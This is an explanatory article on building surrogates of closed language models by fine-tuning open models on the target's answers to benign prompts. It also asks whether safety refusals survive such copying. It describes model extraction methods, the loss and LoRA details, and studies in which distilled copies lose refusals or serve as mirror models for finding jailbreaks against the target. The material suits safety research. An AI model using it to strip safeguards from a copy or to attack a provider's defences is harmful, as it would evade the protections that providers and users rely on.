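# Building a surrogate of a closed language model from benign prompts and the model's answers

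## What a surrogate of a closed model is

A surrogate of a closed language model is a second model trained to answer as the closed one does, with weights that its owner can inspect. It is trained on questions and the closed model's replies, and the questions can all be harmless. Researchers have made such copies of chat models since 2023, and of simpler systems since at least 2016. Surrogates matter for AI safety because providers put a lot of work into making closed models refuse dangerous requests, and a copy trained only on harmless exchanges may not refuse them.

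### Closed models, open models and distillation

A language model consists of weights, usually billions of numbers, and code that uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate an answer, the code picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to get a model to follow instructions, respond in a certain manner and refuse certain requests.

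*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone who runs such a model can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token. The paper defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text, and gives ChatGPT in a browser as an example. Other software sends prompts to closed models and receives replies through an API (application programming interface).

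Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method, and AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. In the classic method, probability distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each alternative token at every position. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) traces this method to 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In text-only distillation, the student gets only the teacher's answer, so it sees one token at each position instead of the whole distribution. This is the only option with most closed models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that probability distillation is also difficult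 because teacher and student often split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to line up.

The closed model being copied is the target. The open-weight model that the copier fine-tunes is the starting model, and after fine-tuning it is the surrogate. It matters a good deal whether the starting model has only been pretrained or has already learned to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A benign prompt does not ask for harmful content and would not normally be refused. Benign-only distillation uses nothing from the target except its answers to benign prompts.

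A surrogate produces text similar to the target model's, but it has its own weights, and building it does not recover the target's. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) classes this as "functionality extraction", separate from attacks that extract training data or are aimed at prompts.

### Where a closed service's refusals come from

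A refusal is a reply that declines a request. In a closed service, several different mechanisms can produce one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models from July 2026, describes a fairly typical set of them.

Some refusals come from a model's weights, and others come from instructions. OpenAI trains its models to follow its content policies, and it tests that training by running the model without the surrounding safeguards. A provider can also put its own text, called the system prompt, before what the user writes. OpenAI uses a system prompt to tell GPT-5.6 when it must ask the user for confirmation, such as before a financial transaction, partly because OpenAI can then update the rules quickly.

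Classifiers are a third source. These separate programs screen inputs and outputs, and they can block an answer even if the model itself would have given it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system protecting Anthropic's Claude models that combines a linear probe with a smaller language model fine-tuned to assess a whole exchange between user and assistant. The probe is a simple formula applied to the protected model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while working). It selects exchanges for further checking, and the system then scores those using both the probe and the small model. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models also run with activation classifiers, which can stop an answer midway, and OpenAI has other systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations.

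A copier sees only the final text. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, point out that the API hides the reasons for a refusal and any safety labels. "I can't help with that" may come from the weights, from a line in the system prompt, or from a classifier that overrode a compliant draft, and an outsider can't reliably tell which. Michaelov and colleagues call the general difficulty the credit assignment problem.

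The answer can also depend on who is asking and when. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A surrogate therefore copies a service as it behaved towards one customer over one period.

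A surrogate also has to fit everything it copies into a single set of weights. It can learn at most the visible effects of a classifier that guards the target, and benign prompts produce hardly any. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* have a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, so someone who sent a thousand ordinary prompts to build a surrogate would be blocked about once. Refusals trained into the target are nearly as rare in the answers, since a benign prompt is by definition one that the target normally answers.

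### Why people build surrogates

One reason to build a surrogate is research. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that mechanistic study, meaning work on a model's internal states, is impossible with a closed model. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) suggests training an open student model on the proprietary model's text, then inspecting and stress-testing the student. The findings apply to the closed model only as far as the student resembles it in the respect being studied. Two models can reach the same answer through different internal processes, and researchers can't inspect the closed model's internals to check.

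Money is another motive for copying a closed model. Anthropic says distillation lets a competitor acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. The potential gain depends on the target. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test of finding issues in which GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. But GLM-5.3 was within three points of the next-best closed model, so a copier with a good starting model would have little to gain from most of the closed models in that comparison.

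The remaining motive is misuse. A person may want the target's abilities without the provider's safeguards, or a private copy on which to look for the target's weak points. Anthropic writes that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. Its announcement includes no measurement of this, but Jahan and Sun report one for a medical model.

### From copied classifiers to copied chatbots

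The early work concerned classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a few categories. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a company offering similar services (they had trained the victims themselves, in their own accounts). The simplest case shows why this could work so well. A logistic regression model takes an input *x* made of *d* numbers and returns a confidence

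p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where the *d* weights *w* and the constant β are the secret. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is a linear equation in the unknowns. With *d* + 1 queries the copier has *d* + 1 such equations and can solve for the model. The team needed 650 queries for an Amazon model that recognised digits and 4,013 for the larger of two BigML decision trees, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tried. When a service returned only the category, without the confidence, copying could take up to a hundred times as many queries, but it still worked for many kinds of model.

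Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a local substitute for a remotely hosted neural network, using only the categories that the network returned. They wanted the substitute's boundaries between categories to fall roughly where the target's did, because inputs that mislead one network then often mislead the other. The substitute's accuracy mattered little to them. Much of the later safety interest in surrogates rests on the same hope that a copy will make the same mistakes as the original.

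Pretrained language models made copying easier by giving the copier a starting point. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied systems built on BERT, a pretrained model that anyone could download. Their queries didn't have to make sense. A copy of a sentiment classifier, trained on the original's responses to random strings of words, reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with the original's 93.1%. The most expensive copy cost about $500 in estimated query fees. Withholding the confidence values barely hindered the copying.

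The same experiments show that a copy can be good at a task without being the same function as the target. Accuracy is how often a copy is right, and fidelity is how closely its answers match the target's, right or wrong. A question-answering copy trained on Wikipedia passages scored 86.1 on the standard test, not far below the target's 90.6. These are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between two answers on a scale to 100. On new queries of the same artificial kind as its training data, the copy's agreement with the target was only 59.2.

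Copying a chat model means copying open-ended text, and Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Alpaca* that this could be done cheaply. They started with 175 human-written examples, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B, which had only been pretrained, on the result. The data cost under $500 and the training under $100. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89, but the test was small and the judges were five of the authors. They made the model for academic research, noted that OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competitors, and said they had not designed adequate safety measures.

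Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly picked up its style but did not become more factually accurate. They fine-tuned pretrained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and other outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on a benchmark of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also used one 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after fine-tuning on the most data. Narrower imitation worked much better, with the same LLaMA scoring 27 after fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers to synthetic questions like those in the benchmark. Starting with a larger model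 also helped more than adding imitation data.

In one of their smaller results, Gudibande and colleagues found that the imitations became less toxic as the data grew, and attributed this to the models learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. They used conversations that users had chosen to share, filtered for duplicates and language but not restricted to benign subjects, so we can infer little from this about a copy that never sees a refusal. Mu, He and colleagues (2025) did use benign data in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, and reported that a local "mirror model" of GPT-3.5 Turbo could help expose weaknesses in the target's own safeguards.

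The pessimism about ability has not held up, at least for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six smaller open models that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company reports that these beat small models it trained directly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but *s1* (2025) got strong reasoning from a Google model's traces on 1,000 questions, picked from an initial 59,000. Such traces spell out the steps of a solution, so a student can learn far more from them than from a bare answer. Providers have responded by hiding the full reasoning or showing a summary, but *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that students still recover some ability from the summaries.

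The evidence is weaker for ordinary chat. Chi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that already followed instructions, on replies from GPT-5-Chat. With GPT-4o as judge, the student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after plain fine-tuning, and 52.1 after a more elaborate method, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. The plainly fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the better-scoring one did, which gives some support to the older finding about style.

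Nearly all of this work measures what a surrogate can do. The implications for safety depend on whether a surrogate refuses what its target refuses and, if it doesn't, what that means for safeguards that act only on the target's own inputs and outputs.

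## Benign prompts and the target's answers as training data

The training data for a surrogate consist of pairs: a benign prompt x and the answer f(x) that the target gave to it. The whole data set is

D = {(x, f(x)) : x ∈ X},

where f is the target and X is the set of prompts that the copier chose to send. Since D is all that benign-only distillation takes from the target, the surrogate can't inherit any trait that leaves no mark on D.

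### Collecting the pairs

People who build surrogates mostly take their prompts from public datasets. For their medical surrogate, Jahan and Sun pooled 48,000 questions from four of these (MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and EMRQA). They sent each question through an API to the target, the medical model Meditron-7B, and stored the reply word for word. They then drew 25,000 pairs at random for training and kept the rest to measure fidelity. The queries totaled 27.8 million tokens, or about 580 per question.

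Alpaca's 52,000 pairs are towards the upper end for a copy of someone else's model, and other experiments use less data. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, started with 1,000 benign prompts, capped each answer at 256 tokens and removed answers that repeated themselves or broke down. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions. Half of their training signal comes from Dolly's reference answers and half from the teacher's token probabilities, so their method needs more than the teacher's text.

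Increasing the number of pairs from a thousand to fifty thousand gives the surrogate more examples of how the target handles the kinds of request in X, but no information about the kinds that X leaves out.

### Deciding what counts as benign

Jahan and Sun describe no separate filter, and their prompts count as benign because of their source. That is reasonable for banks of medical questions but riskier for general instruction sets. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,600 refusals from public data of the kind used to teach models to follow instructions. Anyone who reuses prompts from such data will include some that a model is likely to refuse.

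Not all of those prompts are harmful. Von Recum and colleagues divide refusals into "should not" (for example, the request is illegal or invades someone's privacy) and "cannot". A harmless request may get a "cannot" refusal, as when a user asks a text-only model for a picture or asks it to fix a program without pasting in the code. The team did not address which requests a model ought to refuse, because judgements on that vary with culture, law and personal outlook.

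A copier can use other language models to filter out harmful prompts. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had three models vote on whether each prompt was safe. Judged against reference labels, the vote passed 96% of the safe prompts and 16% of the toxic ones, while human experts passed 94.7% and 8%. The team calculated that if a tenth of the raw prompts are toxic, 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic too. That would be about 450 harmful requests in a data set of 25,000. If only one raw prompt in a hundred is toxic, the number falls to about 40, so the source of the prompts matters at least as much as the filter. The choice of judges also matters, and the team rejected Claude 3 Opus after finding it too conservative. If the target refuses the harmful requests that pass the filter, the data set will contain safety refusals even though it was meant to have none.

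*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) labels its prompts by rule instead. It has 141 requests for help with computational protein design, in 47 sets of three that share a task but differ in the protein. A request is benign if it concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag. It is borderline if the protein comes from an organism that laboratories must handle under high containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. It is dual-use if the protein is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. Anyone can reproduce these labels, but a target's refusals may not match them.

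A benign prompt is defined as one that has no harmful content and that the target is unlikely to refuse. A harmless question that looks dangerous meets only the first condition.

### What the answers show and what they hide

An answer shows what the target knows, or at least asserts, about a subject, along with the target's usual length, layout and tone. It also shows caution that stops short of refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies on a five-step scale: a direct answer, a hedged or partial one, a plain refusal, a refusal that cites policy, and a shutdown that rejects even similar safe requests. Benign prompts can draw a lot of hedging. When Weidener and colleagues tested 19 recent models, about 18% of the replies to benign-tier prompts were neither full answers nor outright refusals. A surrogate can learn from such replies to add warnings,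 but this is different from learning to refuse, because a dangerous answer is still dangerous with a warning attached.

The text of an answer doesn't show how close the target came to answering differently. Chat models normally sample their tokens, so a prompt can get a different answer each time. Jahan and Sun, and König and colleagues, instead had the target choose the most probable token at every step, which makes f a function with one answer per prompt. But a prompt that the target would refuse one time in five when sampling then looks the same as one it would never refuse.

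Prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers are uncommon, but they exist. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,063 harmless or controversial prompts to six commercial models, then sent each refused prompt four more times to the model that had refused it. The number of prompts that got both refusals and answers ranged from 9 to 144, depending on the model.

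Some services mark replies that a classifier has blocked, which let Jordan log these blocks separately from the models' own refusals. The copier still doesn't see the classifier's scores for everything it let through. Weidener and colleagues also tried 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. The four Claude models refused every time, but all of those refusals came from a filter in the service, so we can't tell from this test what the models would have written without it.

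The largest gap in D is the target's behaviour on harmful requests, since the copier never sends any.

### Two targets, one data set

Suppose two closed models, A and B, give word-for-word the same answer to every prompt in X, but A always refuses harmful requests while B always complies with them. A copier builds a surrogate of each, using the same starting model and training settings.

1. The two data sets are identical, because D contains only the prompts in X and the answers to them.
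2. Training turns a starting model, a data set and some random choices (such as the order of the examples) into a surrogate. With the same ingredients it produces the same surrogate twice. If the random choices differ, the two surrogates may differ as well, but only by luck and not because one copies A and the other copies B.
3. Given a harmful request, the surrogate either refuses, and so matches A, or complies, and so matches B. It can't match both.
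4. If it refuses a share r of some set of harmful requests, it agrees with A on r of them and with B on 1 − r. The average of the two is one half, however large D is and however clever the training.

So if a surrogate does refuse what its target refuses, the agreement has to come from somewhere other than the target's handling of harmful requests. It may come from the starting model, which perhaps refused the same things already. Or it may come from traces in the benign answers, which the thought experiment excludes by assuming that A and B answer identically. (A copier can also add refusals to the data, but that is no longer benign-only distillation.)

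A surrogate may still be safe under this argument, because a starting model that has learned to refuse may go on refusing. A surrogate of B would then be safer than B itself. So even if a surrogate and its target both refuse 90% of harmful requests, the surrogate may have inherited none of that behavior from the target. To show inheritance, an experimenter has to change the target while keeping the prompts and the starting model fixed.

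*Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) makes a related point with a simple mathematical model, in which there are two classes of request and the only choice is to answer or refuse. Let R be the probability of answering a request that deserves an answer, and S the probability of refusing one that doesn't. Then

logit R + logit S = K, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

K measures how well the model distinguishes the two classes. Making a model more likely to answer every prompt raises R and lowers S but does not change K. In this theory, distillation's effect on the student depends on how differently the teacher behaves on the two classes, as well as on the teacher's accuracy.

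Benign answers show one side of that contrast. A student that starts with R and S both at 95% has a K of about 5.9. If training on benign answers raises R to 99% and the added readiness to answer spreads fully to harmful requests, S drops to about 78%. If the added readiness stays confined to benign requests, S stays at 95%. The outcome depends on the starting model and the training, and A and B would again give the same result.

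### Traces in ordinary answers

The argument's weak point is its premise that A and B agree on everything in X, since two separately trained models would never produce thousands of identical paragraphs. It is not known whether the differences between their answers have anything to do with refusing.

König and colleagues ran an experiment close to this thought experiment. They altered a model's internal activations as it ran so that it refused less, without changing its weights. As judged by GPT-4.1, the share of unsafe replies to 100 harmful prompts rose from 1% to 97% for Llama-2-7B-Chat under the strongest alteration, and from 4% to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The normal and altered versions of each model then answered the same benign prompts, and the team kept only the prompts to which both gave usable answers. The resulting pairs of data sets had the same prompts, with answers from two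 targets that differed mainly in what they refused.

Students of the most altered versions complied with harmful requests clearly more often. If the two versions had given identical answers, their students could have differed only by chance, so the benign answers must have carried something relevant. Checking that the answers look harmless doesn't remove it. *Mechanist* (2026) reports a similar shift in a student whose training data GPT-4o had screened for unsafe content. Such traces were more likely to show up in the experiment by König and colleagues because student and teacher came from the same model family, which someone copying a closed model usually can't arrange.

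### What refusals of harmless requests could reveal

Refusals of harmless requests are much easier to see than such traces. Cui and colleagues define over-refusal as declining to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. A model over-refuses if, for example, it won't tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Models seldom refuse ordinary prompts, so the team had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, and collected 80,000 that passed moderation. About 1,000 of these, each refused by at least three large or recent models, form a hard subset. On that subset, refusal rates ran from 3% for Llama-3.1-70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1. Choosing prompts that models had already refused inflates these rates, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

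Even so, the spread shows roughly how much one edge case can reveal. If a copier knows that the target is one of those two models, an ordinary prompt that both would answer doesn't help tell them apart by their refusals. A single hard prompt drawn at random nearly identifies the target, because a refusal is 33 times as likely from Claude 2.1 as from Llama, and an answer is almost 500 times as likely from Llama as from Claude 2.1.

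Models that over-refuse also tend to refuse more of the requests that really are harmful. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between the March 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals of the hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the later version was also less safe, refusing only 62% of toxic prompts. With a system prompt asking it to be helpful and safe, the later version refused around 35% more of the toxic prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. So two real targets that treat harmful requests as differently as A and B do would probably disagree on some edge cases, and a copier who included enough of these would get two different data sets.

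Such cases have become harder to find. Jordan's six commercial models answered nearly every prompt in the older over-refusal collections. But models still differ widely in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench*, 19 models tested in May 2026 on the same biology prompts had refusal rates ranging from under 1% to about 95%.

These refusals mostly show how strict a target is overall, which can mislead a copier. Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its rate on benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all the prompts. Since the three tiers are equal in size, it must have refused at least 84% of the benign tier, so its score can't be much above 15 points. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 79 points, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at catching dual-use requests, which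 implies that it had become stricter mainly about harmless ones. A copier who saw only the benign tier would have concluded that the model had become stricter overall.

A refusal shows the copier that the target refused, but its wording reveals hardly anything about why. Weidener and colleagues report that Claude models gave the same type of reason in 99.8% of their outright refusals, which suggests a small stock of standard replies.

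Over-refusal can also depend on the prompt template, the fixed text and markers placed around each request. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes a teacher that refused 32% of a set of benign requests under one template and 12% under another. Some of the requests were phrased to resemble attempts to get round safeguards. The student's starting model refused 10% under the first template and 19.5% under the second. Copying the teacher faithfully would therefore have made the student refuse more benign requests under the first template and fewer under the second.

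A copier may never get this information. If they apply the second half of the definition strictly, they will drop every prompt the target refused. That removes the most visible difference between a strict target and a permissive one, leaving only any traces in the answers.

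## Fitting the open model to the answers

Once the copier has the prompt-answer pairs, they use ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the starting model until the target's answers become likely replies to the same prompts. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard method when a target returns only text.

### The training loss

For each pair, the program feeds the model the prompt and the target's answer. At every position in the answer, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, using the prompt and the part of the target's answer that comes before. The program looks up the probability of the token that the target actually wrote there. The loss for the pair is

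L = −Σ ln q(y_j | x, y_1 … y_(j−1)),

where x is the prompt, y_j is the answer's j-th token, and q is the model's probability. The sum covers only the answer. The prompt serves as context, but the model gets no training in producing it.

If the open model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, which is 0.77 per token. The second token contributes 1.39 of the total, the most of the three, because it has the lowest probability.

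The program then calculates how each trainable weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The model gives every token a raw score, which it then converts to a probability. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is q − 1 if the target wrote that token and q otherwise. At the second position, the update therefore pushes the target's token up with a strength of 0.75 and the alternatives down with strengths that add up to 0.75, with the most likely alternatives pushed down most. If the starting model was inclined to begin its reply to a harmless question with "Sorry", that word also loses probability, although no example in the data mentions refusing.

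Jahan and Sun trained on their 25,000 pairs three times in batches of 16, which took about 4,700 updates and 16 hours on a single GPU. The loss fell from 1.79 to 0.15. If this is an average per token, as training software usually reports it, the typical probability that the open model gave to the target's next token rose from 17% to 86%. But the model had already seen these examples, so some of the improvement may be memorisation. König and colleagues got a measurable change in refusals with far less training. They used at most 1,000 pairs, with the same batch size and three passes, so they made fewer than 200 updates.

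This kind of training has a known weakness called exposure bias. The model is trained to continue the target's words, but in use it continues its own. One odd word can lead to text unlike anything in the training data, where further errors are more likely. Chen and colleagues add that training uses only good answers and no examples of what to avoid.

### Training a small part of the model

An eight-billion-weight model is expensive to fine-tune in full, because the program has to store several extra numbers for every weight that it trains. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. The method comes from *LoRA* (2021), and it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. A frozen weight matrix W becomes

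W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights but only a threefold reduction in GPU memory, since the frozen weights still take up space.

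LoRA loses little quality compared with full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 comparisons of loss on held-out text, and LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. But those adapters had between 3.1% and 12.6% as many weights as the model, so a rank-8 adapter may fall further behind. Thinking Machines, which offers fine-tuning as a service, recommends in its *LoRA primer* putting adapters on all the weight matrices. Adapters on the attention layers alone (the layers that combine information from different tokens) do worse, even with the same number of trainable weights. Jahan and Sun put rank-8 adapters on the attention layers and on the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

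Knowing that a model was trained with LoRA isn't enough to judge how much of the starting model, including its refusals, survives. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA changes a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, which might suggest that it preserves more refusals. But *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes this largely to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Earlier comparisons used only the learning rate at which each method learned best. With a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less, and the paper reports that some fully fine-tuned version always learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

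Fine-tuning can remove refusals even though the original weights W are frozen, because the surrogate runs on W + BA, and BA can cancel a behaviour that W alone would produce. Freezing W does make it easy to compare the surrogate with the starting model on the same prompts, since removing the adapter restores the starting model exactly.

### Choosing the starting model

A model that has only been pretrained rarely refuses requests, because its training text contains some refusals but nobody has trained it to decline. If a surrogate built on such a model refuses most harmful requests, that behavior probably did not come from the starting model. An instruction-tuned model already refuses some requests, so a researcher who starts from one may mistakenly attribute those refusals to the target.

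It is easy to credit training on the target's answers with agreement that already existed. König and colleagues trained control surrogates on the answers of unaltered models. The Llama surrogate gave unsafe replies to 2% of harmful prompts, compared with 1% for its target, and the Qwen surrogate to 6%, compared with 4%. These rates are close, but each surrogate started as the same model it was copying, so the two agreed before training began. Jahan and Sun's case is less extreme, but their starting model declined 11 of 50 harmful medical requests before it was trained on any of the target's answers.

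The remedy is to measure refusals before training as well as after. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* uses a fixed set of 200 benign and 200 harmful requests to measure the student's refusals before training and eight times during each pass through the data, with the teacher's refusals as a reference. The chat template should stay the same throughout, because it also affects refusals. These measurements matter even if the starting model has strong safety training, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on as few as 100 benign examples can undo much of it.

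The names papers give their starting models are unreliable, so readers should also check which model an experiment used. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes Llama3-8B as a "pre-trained local model", but its list of downloads points to the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. In the results of Chen and colleagues, "Base" means an instruction-tuned model before distillation.

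The starting model also limits what a surrogate can learn. Liang and colleagues fitted pretrained-only OPT models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters to a target model's translations. For German to English, larger models did steadily better. For Russian to English, size made little difference below 30 billion parameters, and even the largest model did worse than a 1.3-billion-parameter model did on German. They suggest that a model needs some Russian from pretraining before the target's translations can help it much.

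Model families can also respond differently to the same data. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on 200,000 GPT-5-Chat replies and tested them on prompts from Dolly, which were not in the training data. The scores of all three Qwen models fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points, while both Llama models gained more than a point.

### Sampled text and full probabilities

Suppose the target has a 3% chance of opening its reply to some harmless prompt with a refusal. In probability distillation, the copier can see this from one query. The loss at the first position is

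−Σ p(v) ln q(v),

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, p is the target's probability and q the surrogate's. This is lowest when q equals p, so training moves the surrogate towards refusing 3% of the time. (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give the usual version, which mixes a term of this kind with the ordinary loss on the correct answer.)

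With text alone, the copier gets one sampled answer, which contains no refusal 97 times out of 100. In training, the token the target happened to write then counts as the only right one. The copier would have to send the same prompt 99 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

But text can be more informative when there are many samples. The text loss at that position, averaged over all the tokens the target might have sampled, equals the probability loss above, so the two methods would have the same optimum with unlimited samples. If the copier sends 25,000 different prompts, each with a 3% chance of a refusal, the data should contain about 750 refusals. The surrogate could learn from these roughly how often the target refuses, though it would get much weaker evidence about which prompts are riskier.

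The difference can be very large for refusals that depend on a rare cue. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) planted refusals that a trigger sets off. These refusals hardly passed to students through sampled text, but appeared in up to 85.5% of triggered replies after probability distillation.

Some services have revealed some of the model's probabilities. When Liang and colleagues did their experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo returned the probabilities of up to five candidate tokens. Training on these gave 75.9% accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 76.0% for training on the text alone. The experiment used only 64 queries, so it is weak evidence about what probabilities could add in a larger one.

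### The LoRD objection to plain imitation

Liang and colleagues argue that imitation is the wrong way to copy an aligned model. Developers usually train such a model last with reinforcement learning from human preferences, which widens the gap between the probability of a preferred answer and that of a rejected one. Imitation only raises the probability of a given answer. The team predicts that a model trained by imitation will memorise the target's particular wording and do worse on new prompts.

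Their alternative, Locality Reinforced Distillation or LoRD, gets preferences without asking anyone for them. The surrogate writes two answers of its own to a prompt for which the copier already has the target's answer, y*. As training proceeds, the program checks which of the two has gained more probability. Learning from y* should also make similar answers likelier, so the program treats the one that gained more as the better answer, y⁺, and the other as the worse, y⁻. (If y⁺ doesn't meet a set threshold, the target's own answer takes its place.) Leaving out a final rescaling, the program minimises

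ln [q(y⁻) / q(y⁺)] + clip( ln [q(y⁻) / q(y*)] ).

The first term favours the better of the surrogate's own answers over the worse. The second favours the target's answer over that worse answer, and "clip" limits this term's size to keep training stable. Without the second term, training failed to converge, so LoRD still depends on the target's text.

The theoretical case for LoRD over imitation is weaker than it first looks. It isn't clear why a copy's training should resemble the original's when the copier only wants the same answers. The LoRD paper's analysis also concludes that the two methods reach the same result with enough samples, though its proof has the loss fall to zero, which strictly requires a target with only one possible answer to each prompt. The objection to imitation is therefore about efficiency. The paper calculates that imitation would need a number of queries that grows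 exponentially with the length of the answer. But that assumes the copier must cover every possible answer, and the paper's own imitation baseline learned a lot from 16 queries.

Here are some of the results with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model. BLEU-4 measures how closely the short word sequences in an answer match those in a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

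| Task | Queries | Measure | Target | Starting model | Imitation | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | BLEU-4 | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| German to English | 16 | BLEU-4 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | BLEU-4 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| Physical reasoning (PIQA) | 64 | Accuracy, % | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Questions to database code (WikiSQL) | 64 | BLEU-4 | 24.4 | 8.1 | 18.8 | 20.4 |
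| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 64 | BLEU-4 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitation. LoRD usually adds a little more, but its lead is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs on PIQA and Finnish-to-English translation, and no larger on the other tasks. Its clearest advantage is that it needs fewer queries, with performance on PIQA levelling off after about 87% fewer than imitation needed.

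Some of the improvement is probably a change of format. On WikiSQL, the starting model's output already contained 66% of the reference code in the right order, slightly more than the target's did, but only 23% of the starting model's output matched the reference. After imitation, the surrogate's output contained 56% of the reference code, and 56% of that output matched the reference, so the surrogate had mainly stopped writing surplus text.

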